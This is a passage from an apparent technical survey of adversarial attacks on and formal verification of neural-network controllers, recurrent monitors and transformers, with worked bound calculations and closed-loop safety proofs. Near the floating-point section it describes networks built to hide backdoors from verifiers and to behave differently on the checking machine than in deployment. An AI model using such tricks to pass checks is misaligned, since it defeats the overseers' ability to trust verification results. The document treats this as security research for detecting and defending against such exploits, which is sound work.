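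For these reasons, a lack of recorded attacks would be weak evidence that attacks are rare. Suppose investigators examine 3,000 failures and find no attack. If they would recognise every attack, they can be 95% confident that attacks cause fewer than 0.1% of such failures. If they would recognise only one attack in ten, the limit rises to 1%. Unreported failures weaken the conclusion further, because the failures examined may not represent all failures.

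### Easier sabotage and natural disturbances

Attacks of this kind may well stay rare because a saboteur usually has simpler methods. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or take it down, which affects every car and human driver. The stickers in the test by Wang and colleagues worked in 2 of 30 combinations, and an attacker could not have known in advance which ones. An attacker using a road patch needs a copy of the victim's system and has to place the patch in the middle of the road, where they could leave an obstacle instead.

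The argument is weaker when the pattern achieves something that simple sabotage cannot. A person can't get closer to a tracking drone by walking towards it, because the drone backs away to keep its distance. The umbrella overcomes this, so someone being followed by a drone has a reason to use it. A sticker on a sign may also go unnoticed for longer than a missing sign. Gupta and Passerone add that such physical attacks need no access to the vehicle's computers, and that attackers can copy them cheaply from place to place.

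Natural disturbances can cause some of the same failures as attacks. Rampazzi says the false depth readings "can also happen naturally", for example with the regular stripes of a fence. Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment in which sunlight reflected from a round mirror made a classifier misread a 30 km/h sign as 80. The researchers aimed the mirror, but a window or a parked car can also reflect sunlight onto a sign.

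The strength of this reply depends on how precise the harmful input has to be. Fences and reflections are common, and a vehicle may pass the same ones every day, so a weakness to them is an ordinary safety defect. Optimised patterns are much less likely to occur by chance. Several of the umbrellas failed against the commercial drones even though their designers had optimised them to fool a tracker, so a shop-bought umbrella is unlikely to have the same effect. Likewise, a patch that looks like dirt and steers a car out of its lane does not show that real dirt would do so. To test whether it would, researchers would need to drive the system over many dirty roads and count the failures.

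## Proofs about a network and the input sequence it reads

A proof has to cover every input in the allowed set, whereas attacks and road tests try inputs one at a time. The set is usually far too large to try in full, so verifiers calculate with ranges of values. How much they can prove depends mainly on how well they track the connections between those ranges.

### One small network, bounded three ways

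Many networks use the ReLU function, which returns a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into 0. Take a network with two inputs and two ReLUs:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5, y is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. Suppose a positive y means "safe" and each input may shift by up to ε = 0.4. The property to prove is that y stays positive whenever x1 is between 0.6 and 1.4 and x2 is between 0.1 and 0.9.

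*Interval arithmetic*, the simple method from the normalisation example, calculates each range separately. The sum x1 + x2 lies between 0.7 and 2.3, and the difference x1 − x2 lies between −0.3 and 1.3. After the ReLUs, the ranges are 0.7 to 2.3 and 0 to 1.3, so y is at least 0.7 − 1.3 = −0.6. This bound does not determine the sign of y. It is loose because it combines the smallest sum, which needs x1 = 0.6, with the largest difference, which needs x1 = 1.4.

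*Linear relaxation* avoids this by keeping x1 and x2 in the formulas. The sum is always positive, so its ReLU changes nothing. The difference can have either sign, and the verifier replaces its ReLU with a straight line that is never below it. For a value v between a negative l and a positive u, the line is

ReLU(v) ≤ u · (v − l) / (u − l)

With l = −0.3 and u = 1.3, this is 0.8125 · (v + 0.3). Substituting it gives

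y ≥ (x1 + x2) − 0.8125 · (x1 − x2 + 0.3) = 0.1875 · x1 + 1.8125 · x2 − 0.24375

The right-hand side is smallest at x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.1, where it equals 0.05, which proves the property. In a deep network, *bound propagation* repeats this substitution layer by layer, from the output back to the inputs.

*Splitting* treats the two signs of x1 − x2 as separate cases. If the difference is positive or zero, y equals 2 · x2, which is at least 0.2. If it is negative, y equals x1 + x2, which is at least 0.7. The smallest possible value is therefore 0.2, which the network outputs whenever x2 = 0.1, because x1 is always at least 0.1 here.

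| Method | Lower bound on y at ε = 0.4 | Proves that y is positive for ε up to |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −0.6 | 0.25 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.05 | 0.417 |
| Splitting on the sign | 0.2 (exact) | 0.5 |

At ε = 0.45, for example, linear relaxation is inconclusive, because its bound is −0.1 although y is never below 0.1.

*Branch-and-bound* combines the last two methods. It computes a linear bound, splits the problem if the bound is too loose, and repeats this on each part that remains unproved. It can split on the sign of a ReLU's input, as above, or cut the range of a network input in half. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that cuts the input with the largest product of range width and coefficient size in the linear bound. Both ranges here are 0.8 wide, so the rule picks x2, which has by far the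 larger coefficient. Cutting x2 at 0.5 raises the bound from 0.05 to the exact value of 0.2, while cutting x1 at 1 raises it only to 0.1.

The drawback is the number of cases, which can reach 2^30, or about a billion, if 30 ReLUs can each have an input of either sign. Most searches need far fewer, because many branches are proved long before every sign is fixed. But in the worst case the work grows exponentially with network size, and the problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for all networks is very unlikely to exist.

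### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers first stored its advice in a table of about two gigabytes, then explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks. Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

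Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested these networks in *Reluplex*. Each network has 300 ReLUs, many more than earlier exact verifiers could handle. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. It starts with values that may violate some ReLU relations and repairs the violations one at a time. It splits the problem into two cases, based on the sign of a ReLU's input, only when repeated repairs of that ReLU fail.

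Under one property, a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applied, in just under eight hours of computing. Another property limits the "clear of conflict" score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Checking this one took more than four days. Reluplex proved it for 41 of 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four. Reluplex also found counterexamples to some other properties.

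These proofs cover whole regions of flight situations. Each of the five inputs has a physical meaning, so an engineer can write "close, straight ahead and approaching" as a few inequalities. Because no one can describe all camera images that contain a stop sign this way, and the same problem arises for sound and most sensor streams, researchers instead prove *local robustness* for such inputs, which means that the output stays the same near one recorded input. These proofs don't cover inputs that lie outside the neighborhoods of the chosen recordings.

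These are still open-loop proofs about single advisories, so they do not establish that two aircraft stay apart.

### Faster verifiers and the yearly competition

The tool α,β-CROWN has repeatedly won VNN-COMP, the yearly competition described in the first section. Li and colleagues explain that it first runs a gradient attack, because a counterexample would settle the question immediately. If the attack fails, the tool computes one set of linear bounds. If those are too loose, it begins branch-and-bound, which splits the problem into smaller parts, and searches for counterexamples again in those parts. If it runs out of time, it reports an inconclusive result.

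The tool gets much of its speed from graphics processors. Computing a linear bound takes about as long as computing a gradient, and the tool can do it for tens of thousands of parts at once. Older exact methods mostly work through their cases one at a time.

The α in the name stands for the slope of the line that bounds a ReLU from below. The line above the ReLU is fixed by its two end points, but the line below can be any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. In the small example, a lower line with slope 0 gives the upper bound y ≤ 2.3, and one with slope 1 gives y ≤ 1.8, which is exact. The best slope differs from neuron to neuron, so the tool adjusts all the slopes by gradient descent. A poorly chosen slope makes the bound looser but still valid.

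VNN-COMP still includes the ACAS Xu properties. The leading tools now prove or disprove nearly all of them within a limit of about two minutes each. The improvement over Reluplex comes partly from faster hardware, but also from better bounds and better choices of where to split.

Progress in verifying ACAS Xu is weak evidence of progress on networks with memory. Meng and colleagues reviewed 39 verification methods in 2022 and noted that most of the work dealt with plain classifiers, which process each input separately.

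### Unrolling a recurrent network

A verifier can turn a recurrent network into an ordinary one by *unrolling* it, which means making one copy of the network for each time step and feeding each copy's stored values into the next. The unrolled network computes exactly the same outputs as the original, but for a sequence of 100 readings it is 100 times as large.

Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, show how linear bounds pass through such a network. With two time steps, the network is

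a1 = σ(W · a0 + U · x1 + b)
a2 = σ(W · a1 + U · x2 + b)
F = V · a2 + c

Here x1 and x2 are the readings at steps 1 and 2, a0 is the starting memory, a1 and a2 are the hidden states, and F contains one score per label. The matrices W, U and V hold the weights, b and c are constants, and σ is a function such as ReLU or tanh (an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1).

To find an upper bound on the score of label j, the verifier starts at the output and works backwards. It replaces σ at step 2 with straight lines, using the upper line where a hidden value has a positive weight in the score and the lower line where the weight is negative. With Λ2 for the weights multiplied by the slopes of these lines, and η2 for the total of their constant terms, this gives

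F_j ≤ Λ2 · (W · a1 + U · x2 + b) + η2 + c_j

The hidden state a1 now has the weights Λ2 · W. Treating σ at step 1 in the same way produces Λ1 and η1, and the bound becomes

F_j ≤ Λ1 · W · a0 + Λ1 · U · x1 + Λ2 · U · x2 + (Λ1 + Λ2) · b + η1 + η2 + c_j

Only the readings x1 and x2 can still vary. If each of their values can shift by up to ε, the largest possible increase is ε times the sum of the absolute values in Λ1 · U and Λ2 · U. Swapping the upper and lower lines gives a lower bound. The label is proved robust if its lower bound is higher than the upper bound of every other label.

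The formula also shows why long sequences are difficult. The straight lines lose precision in the constant terms η, and the formula already multiplies the terms from step 1 by Λ2 · W. In a sequence of 30 steps, the imprecision of the first step passes through 29 such multiplications. This imprecision also widens the ranges at every later step, so more neurons have inputs that can be positive or negative, and the straight lines fit those neurons worst.

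### Splitting one early neuron

Lin and Hong reduce this loss by splitting a few well-chosen neurons. They illustrate this with a two-step network and ε = 0.05. The proof fails because the lower bound for the correct label, 0.18, is below the highest upper bound for another label, 0.21. The inputs to two neurons can take either sign, ranging from −0.04 to 0.09 for the one at step 1 and from −0.02 to 0.05 for the one at step 2.

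For a ReLU, the vertical distance between the upper and lower lines is −l · u / (u − l). This distance is 0.028 for the first neuron and 0.014 for the second, and only the first passes through the memory before reaching the output, so the verifier splits the first. The correct label then has a lower bound of 0.23 against 0.19 for its closest rival in the positive case, and 0.27 against 0.17 in the negative case. Verification succeeds in both cases, so the label is robust and the verifier does not need to split the second neuron.

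A real network has many hidden values that could be split. Lin and Hong rank them by an estimate of how much each contributes to the score of the correct label, then split the top five in order of time. Splitting on each value doubles the number of cases, so five values take at most 31 splits per run.

The tests used the first 50 examples of each dataset. One dataset consists of small photographs cut into 8 to 32 strips, which the network reads as a sequence. For each example, the test raised ε in steps of 0.001 until plain bound propagation failed, then applied splitting at that value. The table shows how many examples splitting proved for networks with 64 hidden values.

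| Time steps | ReLU network | tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| 12 | 26 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| 24 | 12 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| 32 | 12 of 50 | 4 of 50 |

The gains are small. A success in this table means that the provable ε rose by at least 0.001, the only increase tested. On a second dataset of pen strokes, splitting proved only 3 of 50 examples for the ReLU network and 6 of 50 for the tanh network at 45 time steps. For small LSTMs with eight hidden values, it proved 38 of the 49 failed examples at two time steps and 15 of 50 at seven.

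Splitting always took longer than bound propagation alone. It added more time for tanh networks than for ReLU networks, because the verifier has to fit new lines to tanh in every branch, while a ReLU becomes exactly linear once its sign is fixed. Ranking the neurons took little time by comparison.

### Proofs for LSTMs

An LSTM is harder to bound than a simple recurrent network because it multiplies one varying quantity by another. Its hidden value is σ(o) · tanh(c), where σ is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, and o controls how much of the stored value c the LSTM outputs. A verifier needs one plane below this curved surface and another above it, and no simple formula gives the best planes.

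*POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) introduced linear bounds for such networks, using gradient descent to search for each plane. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced a faster method called Prover. It picks 100 random points on the surface and finds the plane that lies as close as possible below all of them. This plane may rise above the surface between the points, so Prover calculates its maximum height above the surface exactly and lowers it by that amount, which makes the bound valid whichever points were picked.

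Choosing the tightest plane for each neuron does not always give the best final bound. In an example with one LSTM cell, Ryou and colleagues must show that the correct score minus the wrong one is positive. With the tightest planes, the lower bound on this difference is −0.11. Prover then computes five candidate planes for each surface and uses gradient descent to find the mixture that gives the highest lower bound. This raises the bound to 0.01, which completes the proof.

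The comparison with POPQORN used an LSTM that reads a picture of a handwritten digit in seven slices. Finding the largest provable change to the first slice took an average of 2,160 seconds with POPQORN, 65 seconds with Prover using single planes and 348 seconds with Prover using mixed planes. Both versions of Prover also proved robustness to larger changes than POPQORN did, although the comparison covered only ten pictures. For all three methods, the largest provable changes were smaller in the early slices than in the late ones, as the two-step formula suggests.

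When every slice could change by up to 0.01, the number of slices mattered much more than the size of the network:

| Slices | Hidden values per layer | Layers | Proved, single planes | Proved, mixed planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 89% | 91% |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 65% | 95% |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 56% | 63% |

Prover also works on sound. A speech network usually receives the strength of the sound in various frequency bands, which software computes from the recording with squares and logarithms. Ryou and colleagues derived linear bounds for these steps as well, so their proofs cover changes to the recording itself. When they used plain intervals for the squares and logarithms, the share of spoken digits they could verify fell from 70% to 20% at one limit on the size of the change. The normalisation step at CERN poses the same kind of problem.

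These speech proofs cover only very small changes to the input. The 70% figure applies at −80 decibels relative to the loudest point of the recording, which means that no sample may change by more than one ten-thousandth of the loudest one. In a 16-bit recording at full volume, that is about three of the 32,768 steps between silence and the maximum. On a harder task with 35 spoken words, Prover succeeded on 75% of recordings at −110 decibels and 46% at −100. These limits are about a tenth and a third of one step, less than the rounding error of the recording. The results show that the method works on a realistic speech pipeline, but they offer little protection against background noise or a deliberate attack.

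The largest network in these tests has four LSTM layers of 256 hidden values each. It recognises human activities from up to six seconds of motion-sensor data, much like the network that Deka and colleagues attacked. Prover also produced proofs for this network, and it ran faster than it did on speech because it had only six labels to compare.

### Invariants instead of copies

A verifier can avoid unrolling by proving a rule about the memory that holds at every step. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, illustrate this with a network that stores one number m, which starts at 0:

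new m = ReLU(m + x)

Each input x is between −3 and 3, and the new m is also the output. The task is to prove that the output stays below 16 for five steps. The proposed rule is that m is at most 3 · (t − 1) at the start of step t. It holds at step 1 because m starts at 0. If it holds at step t, the new m is at most 3 · (t − 1) + 3 = 3 · t, so it also holds at step t + 1. The output is therefore at most 15 through step 5.

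A rule of this kind is called an *inductive invariant*. Checking it requires only one copy of the network. The verifier treats the stored value and the time t as ordinary inputs, restricts them to values that satisfy the rule, and checks whether a single step can violate it. If a step can, the rule is too strict and the tool loosens it. If the rule holds but is too weak to prove the desired property, the tool tightens it.

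On a small network, this method took 2.5 seconds to check a property over 180 time steps, while a verifier that unrolls the network had not finished after 24 hours. Jacoby and colleagues then ran 2,850 checks on six speaker-recognition networks, with sequences of 2 to 20 steps. Half of the checks took less than 5.4 seconds. The tool proved the property in 67% of all checks, and the rest were inconclusive.

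These proofs establish less than the ones for LSTMs. They rule out a switch from the correct speaker to the second most likely one, but not to any of the other 18. Each undisturbed input was a random vector repeated at every step, unlike real speech. The networks used ReLU and had at most eight memory values per layer, and the paper leaves LSTMs to later work.

The rules are also restrictive because each limit has to grow in proportion to time. For the 0.9 monitor from the theory section, the tightest rule of this form allows a shift of ε per step, or 180ε after 180 readings, but the true shift never exceeds 10ε. The tool proved less for longer sequences because its limits kept rising while the stored values did not. A constant limit would suit a monitor in which the effect of older readings fades, and it would hold for sequences of any length.

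### Bounding sensitivity instead of a label

For monitors that forecast a quantity instead of assigning a label, a limit on how far the output can move is more useful than a proof that a label stays the same. Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, compute a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the network can magnify a change in its inputs and starting memory. They measure all changes in the L2 norm. The slope of tanh is always between 0 and 1, so when its input changes, its output changes in the same direction by at most the same amount. Their method writes this condition for every neuron at every step, then uses convex optimisation to find the smallest L that the conditions can guarantee.

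They tested it on 100 networks that predict the water levels in three connected tanks, over sequences of 1 to 100 steps. To judge how tight the guarantee was, they searched for the most harmful inputs by gradient ascent. The guaranteed L was less than 1% above the largest sensitivity they found at one step, and about 30% above it for long sequences. Ten million random pairs of inputs gave a much lower figure than the gradient search, and the difference grew with sequence length.

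A gap of 30% after 100 steps is far better than one might expect from the label proofs, but the networks were chosen to make it possible. Hamelbeck and Schiffer trained them until the recurrent weights could only shrink a difference between two hidden states, so earlier errors faded. Bonassi and colleagues had pointed out that recurrent networks lacked such a method.

The L2 norm also makes the guarantee weaker when every reading may be wrong. For the 0.9 monitor, the smallest valid L is about 2.3. If each of 100 readings shifts by ε, the input changes by 10ε in the L2 norm, so the guarantee limits the output change to about 23ε, while the output can actually change by at most 10ε.

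Sensitivity was highest for the shortest sequences, because an error in the starting memory had not yet faded. A monitor may therefore be most vulnerable just after a restart.

### Learning a simpler machine

Some properties concern the order of events rather than the size of a disturbance. An engineer might require that a network never accept a log in which a valve opens before a pump has stopped. In *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020) check such rules for networks that read a sequence of symbols and accept or reject it.

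Their method builds a *finite automaton*, a simple machine with a fixed number of states, that approximates the network. It runs the network on many sequences, constructs an automaton that matches the outputs, and checks this automaton against the rule. If the automaton breaks the rule on some sequence, the method runs the network on that sequence. If the network breaks the rule too, the sequence is a counterexample. Otherwise the automaton was wrong, and the method corrects it.

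If the automaton obeys the rule, the method still has to establish that the network accepts nothing the automaton rejects. It does this by random testing, so "property satisfied" is a statistical claim. In the experiments, it meant an error rate below 0.05% with 99.95% confidence, which takes about 15,200 random sequences without a mistake. The claim depends on how the tester draws the sequences, and it does not rule out a rare sequence that the network wrongly accepts and an attacker could find.

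The method is better at finding faults. On 138 artificial test cases with LSTMs, it found mistakes in 109 and took 21 seconds on average. Random testing alone found mistakes in 122 but took 92 seconds, and its counterexamples were ten times as long. Short counterexamples make it easier to see what went wrong. In 81 of the 109 cases, Khmelnitsky and colleagues could also repeat part of the counterexample many times and the network still gave the wrong answer, which suggests a systematic error.

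The table compares what each of these methods establishes for networks with memory, and the longest sequences in the tests described above.

| Method | What a successful run establishes | Time steps in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| POPQORN | No change within ε alters the label | 7 |
| Prover (Ryou and colleagues) | The same | about 15 on average for spoken digits |
| Splitting (Lin and Hong) | The same | up to 45, or 7 for LSTMs |
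| Invariants (Jacoby and colleagues) | No change within ε makes the second most likely label win | up to 20, and 180 on one small network |
| Sensitivity (Hamelbeck and Schiffer) | The output moves by at most L times the total input change | up to 100 |
| Automata (Khmelnitsky and colleagues) | Mistakes are rare in random sequences | no fixed limit |

The cruise controller takes ten readings per second, so 45 steps cover four and a half seconds. An intensive-care monitor runs for days, and none of the label proofs covers its whole input stream. An engineer therefore has to limit the monitor's memory to a short window or prove that the effect of old errors fades over time.

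### Attention

Attention avoids long chains of memory, but its weights depend on the inputs too, which makes them hard to bound.

Suppose a model averages two readings, v1 and v2, with weights w1 and w2 that add up to 1. Both readings lie between 0.9 and 1.1, and each weight lies between 0.3 and 0.7. A weighted average cannot leave the range of the readings, so the output is also between 0.9 and 1.1. Interval arithmetic treats the weights as independent, so it allows both to be 0.3 or both to be 0.7 and returns a range from 0.54 to 1.54.

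Linear bounds can recover the exact answer. For a product w · v whose factors are at least 0.3 and 0.9, one valid bound is

w · v ≥ 0.9 · w + 0.3 · v − 0.27

Adding this bound for both products and using w1 + w2 = 1 gives 0.9 + 0.3 · (v1 + v2) − 0.54, which is at least 0.9. In a real model, however, the weights come from exponentials and a division, which the verifier also has to approximate. If it approximates each weight separately, the approximate weights need not add up to 1.

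*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gave the first such proofs, for sentiment classifiers with up to three layers and changes to the numerical representation of one or two words. *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) proved robustness to changes 28 times as large on average, partly by enforcing that the attention weights add up to 1. It also proved that some classifiers give the same label no matter which words an attacker replaces with their listed synonyms.

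α,β-CROWN accepts the operations that attention needs, so an engineer can give it such a network. That does not mean it will reach an answer. OpenVLA, the robot model from the section on simulated attacks, has about seven billion parameters, far more than the networks in any of these proofs.

### When computers round

A property proved with exact numbers can fail on a real computer, because a 32-bit floating-point number has only about seven significant digits. In this format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards leaves 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Graphics processors may add numbers in different orders depending on the chip, the software library and how many inputs they process together. The same network can therefore produce slightly different outputs on two machines.

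Jia and Rinard (2020) exploited this in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They started from images that a complete verifier had declared robust, adjusted them until they were only just robust, and searched nearby for inputs where rounding changed the label. They found counterexamples inside regions that the verifier had declared safe.

A dishonest developer can make the problem much worse. Suppose part of a network adds 100,000,000 to a small value and then subtracts 100,000,000 from the result. In 64-bit arithmetic the value is almost unchanged, while in 32-bit arithmetic any value below 4 becomes 0. A network that exploits this difference can pass verification and still behave badly in use. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues used large differences in scale to hide a backdoor from a verifier. They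 also found that tiny random changes to the weights defeat their particular attack.

Some verifiers round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the exact output always lies between them. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this is not enough, because the network in use does not compute the exact output. They built networks that detect the precision or the order of operations on the machine where they run and change their behaviour accordingly, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable to these networks.

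For an honestly trained network, a safety margin removes most of the risk. In the small example at the start of this section, the proved bound is 0.05 and rounding errors are around 0.0000001, so no order of operations could make y negative. Larger networks need larger margins. If a layer adds 1,000 terms whose sizes total 100, the worst-case error in 32-bit arithmetic is about 0.006. An engineer can calculate this limit for each layer and treat it as an additional disturbance.

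In a network with memory, rounding adds a new error at every step, and these errors build up or die out in the same way as errors in the readings.

Margins do not protect against a network that was designed to deceive, because its designer can make the rounding errors as large as they like. A buyer who cannot trust the supplier could reject networks with extreme weights, or retrain the network. Another option is integer arithmetic, which many small devices already use. Adding integers gives the same result in any order, as long as no sum exceeds the largest number the device can store, so a proof about the integer network applies exactly to the deployed one. Such proofs are harder to find. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2021) showed in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* that verifying these networks bit for bit is PSPACE-hard. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE-hard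 problems are harder than NP-complete ones, such as verifying a network that uses exact numbers.

### Mistakes in the verifier

A verifier is a large program and can contain errors. A claim that no counterexample exists is much harder to check than a counterexample. The organisers of VNN-COMP can detect a false proof only if another tool or an attack finds a counterexample. On the hardest problems, where only one tool reaches an answer, a false proof could go unnoticed.

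*SoundnessBench* (2024) tests verifiers on networks built to contain counterexamples that ordinary gradient attacks miss. Any tool that reports a proof for one of these networks must be wrong, and the benchmark exposed such errors in leading verifiers. A tool that passes may still have bugs.

A more direct remedy is to have the verifier record a proof of its result. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added this to an existing verifier in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. For each case it rules out, the tool records which inequalities to combine, and with what weights, to reach a contradiction. A much smaller program can then repeat the arithmetic. For the two-input network above, the record would contain little more than the straight line with slope 0.8125 and the final sum. An engineer then has to trust only the small checking program, the specification, and the description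 of the network given to the verifier.

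## Proofs about the controller and the physical system together

A proof about a network shows which commands it can give. Whether those commands keep a car or an aircraft safe depends on how the physical system, called the plant, responds over many steps, so a closed-loop proof has to cover both the network and the plant. If the plant's state is a single number, the calculation is short enough to do by hand.

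### Single decisions and whole runs

Take a plant whose distance x from its target grows by 10% per step without control:

x(t+1) = 1.1 · x(t) + u(t)

The physical system starts within 0.1 of the target and is in danger when x is above 1 or below −1. The controller receives x + δ, where the reading error δ is at most 0.1.

If a controller commands u = −0.05 · (x + δ), the worst reading error changes its command by only 0.005, so a verifier could easily prove it robust at every step. But its corrections are too weak to stabilize the plant. The loop has a coefficient of 1.05, so even with perfect readings, a plant that starts at 0.1 passes 1 at step 48.

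A controller that commands u = −0.6 · (x + δ) is twelve times as sensitive, but its loop recovers from large errors. Suppose x is 0.1 and one reading is too low by 0.5, five times the budget. The controller commands 0.24 instead of −0.06, which pushes x the wrong way, to 0.35. If the next readings are correct, x falls to 0.175 and then to about 0.09. A test that compares single commands would count this as a failure, although the plant never comes near danger.

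### Bounding the loop as a whole

The *reachable set* at step t contains every state the system can be in at that time, from all allowed starting states and errors. Here it is an interval around zero, so its half-width r describes it completely. Substituting the command of the stronger controller into the plant gives

x(t+1) = 1.1 · x(t) − 0.6 · (x(t) + δ(t)) = 0.5 · x(t) − 0.6 · δ(t)

The half-width therefore follows

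new r = 0.5 · r + 0.06

It starts at 0.1, rises slowly and never reaches 0.12, so the system is safe by a wide margin.

Many tools analyse the controller and the plant separately, because this lets engineers combine a fast network verifier with an existing tool for equations of motion. The network verifier finds that the command is at most 0.6 · (r + 0.1) in either direction. The plant tool then adds this whole range to the plant's own growth:

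new r = 1.1 · r + 0.6 · (r + 0.1) = 1.7 · r + 0.06

| Step | Half-width, tracked together | Half-width, bounded separately |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.115 | 0.451 |
| 3 | 0.1175 | 0.827 |
| 4 | 0.119 | 1.465 |

When the state and command are bounded separately, the interval at step 4 includes dangerous states, so the run is inconclusive even though the system is safe. The first step already allows x = 0.1 together with a command of +0.12, which the controller gives only when x is −0.1 and the reading is 0.1 too low. Because the calculation ignores the link between state and command, it treats the controller's corrections as disturbances.

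A verifier can keep the link by writing each state in terms of the original unknowns. After three steps, this gives

x(3) = 0.125 · x(0) − 0.15 · δ(0) − 0.3 · δ(1) − 0.6 · δ(2)

The largest possible value is 0.1175, as in the table. For a neural controller or a nonlinear plant equation, the verifier uses bound propagation instead of an exact formula, and every step adds some imprecision.

Splitting the interval also helps. If the tool cuts it into pieces 0.02 wide at every step, it can pair each state only with commands close to the one the controller would give. Bounding the state and the command separately is then enough to prove that x stays below 0.144. This takes about 15 pieces per step. An equally fine grid has about 11 million pieces with six state variables and about 130 trillion with twelve, so a verifier has to choose carefully where to split.

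With several state variables, the shape of the set matters too. Suppose the reachable set is a square and each step turns it by 45 degrees. A tool that stores only upright boxes has to enclose the tilted square in a box 1.41 times as wide. After eight steps, the true set is still its original size, but the box is 16 times as wide. This growth is called the *wrapping effect*. A tool can avoid it here by storing the set as a *zonotope*, a shape with parallel opposite sides that can point in any direction, which it can rotate without enlarging.

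### Guarantees without a time limit

A proof that uses an invariant set can cover runs of any length by checking a single step. In the example, if x lies between −0.12 and 0.12, so does the next x, because its magnitude is at most 0.5 · 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.12. The starting states lie inside this interval, so x never leaves it for any sequence of reading errors within the budget.

Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, find such sets for neural controllers by combining a network verifier with robust control theory. Their attacker can disturb the readings and the plant at every step, indefinitely. The method looks for a limit Y on the readings and a limit U on the commands that meet two conditions. The network verifier must prove that readings within Y lead only to commands within U, and the plant equations must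 guarantee that commands within U and disturbances within the budget keep the readings within Y. The first reading is within Y, and each later reading depends only on earlier commands and the disturbances, so both limits hold at every step.

For example, take a plant that settles without control, x(t+1) = 0.8 · x(t) + u(t), starting at zero. Its controller commands either 0.1 or −0.1, depending on the sign of the reading. These commands can never move x further than

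0.1 · (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 0.5

With a reading error of at most 0.1, the readings stay within 0.6, so Y = 0.6 and U = 0.1 work. The traditional method multiplies the gains around the loop and requires a result below 1. It fails here because even the smallest reading can cause a command of 0.1, so the controller has no finite gain. Wang and colleagues' method gave a result five times as good as the traditional method did on a cart-pole, where the controller balances a pole on a moving cart. Their attack also found weaknesses that extensive random simulation had missed.

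Their basic theorem requires a plant that is stable without control, but they extend the method to unstable ones. For the plant with coefficient 1.1, an engineer can treat a neural controller as −0.6 times the reading plus a small remainder. Suppose a verifier proves that the remainder is at most 0.02 for every reading up to 0.26. The half-width r of the range of x then becomes 0.5 · r + 0.08 at each step, so x stays within 0.16 and the readings stay within 0.26, the range the proof covers. The open-loop proof about the network is thus one part of a closed-loop proof.

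### Searching backwards from danger

A verifier can also start from the dangerous states and compute which earlier states could lead to them. With the stronger controller, x can pass 1 only if it was above 1.88 one step earlier, a state that is already dangerous, so the search ends after one step. This proves safety for every starting value between −1 and 1, not only for those within 0.1 of the target.

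Backward search suits aircraft collision avoidance because the collision states are few compared with the ways two aircraft can approach each other. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) used it on the early ACAS Xu prototype. They rounded the state to a grid, so each grid cell has a single advisory, and worked backwards from collisions. Where the proof failed, they refined the grid until they found collisions that also happen without the rounding.

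Their assumptions favoured the networks: the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed each advisory instantly, and the other aircraft flew straight. The collisions are therefore strong evidence against the prototype networks, but they do not contradict the open-loop proofs from Reluplex, which cover only single advisories.

For controllers that choose from a short list of actions, an exact search can compute the smallest sensor error that could cause a collision. At each state, an open-loop verifier finds the smallest error that makes the network choose each action. The search builds a tree of possible runs and rates each run by the largest error it needs at any step. It always extends the run with the lowest rating, so the first run that connects a safe state to a dangerous one needs the smallest possible error. The search also returns the false readings that produce this run. If an engineer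 stops the search early, the lowest rating at that point is a lower limit on the error needed for a collision.

Researchers ran this search backwards from sampled collisions between two aircraft, one of them steered by the ACAS Xu networks. They allowed errors in the distance and the two angles but kept the speeds fixed. The smallest error that led to a collision was 0.63% of each reading's range, or about 2.3 degrees for an angle. When only one of the three readings could be wrong, the system was most sensitive to the direction to the other aircraft, where an error of about 5 degrees led to a collision. Most of the runs that ended in a collision needed errors in more than three quarters of their steps, and none needed an error in only one.

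The 0.63% figure is exact for the sampled collision but is not a guaranteed margin for the whole system. Bak and Tran's collisions needed no reading error.

Knowing the exact minimum also lets testers measure how good an attack is. In a cart-pole test, the smallest error that could cause damage within 15 steps was 1.6% of the readings' ranges. The learned attack from Zhang and colleagues (2021) first succeeded at 1.65% and succeeded every time at 2.5%. The attack from Lin and colleagues, which alters the readings only at selected steps, first succeeded at 14.7%. A tester who used only that attack would have overestimated the controller's tolerance about ninefold.

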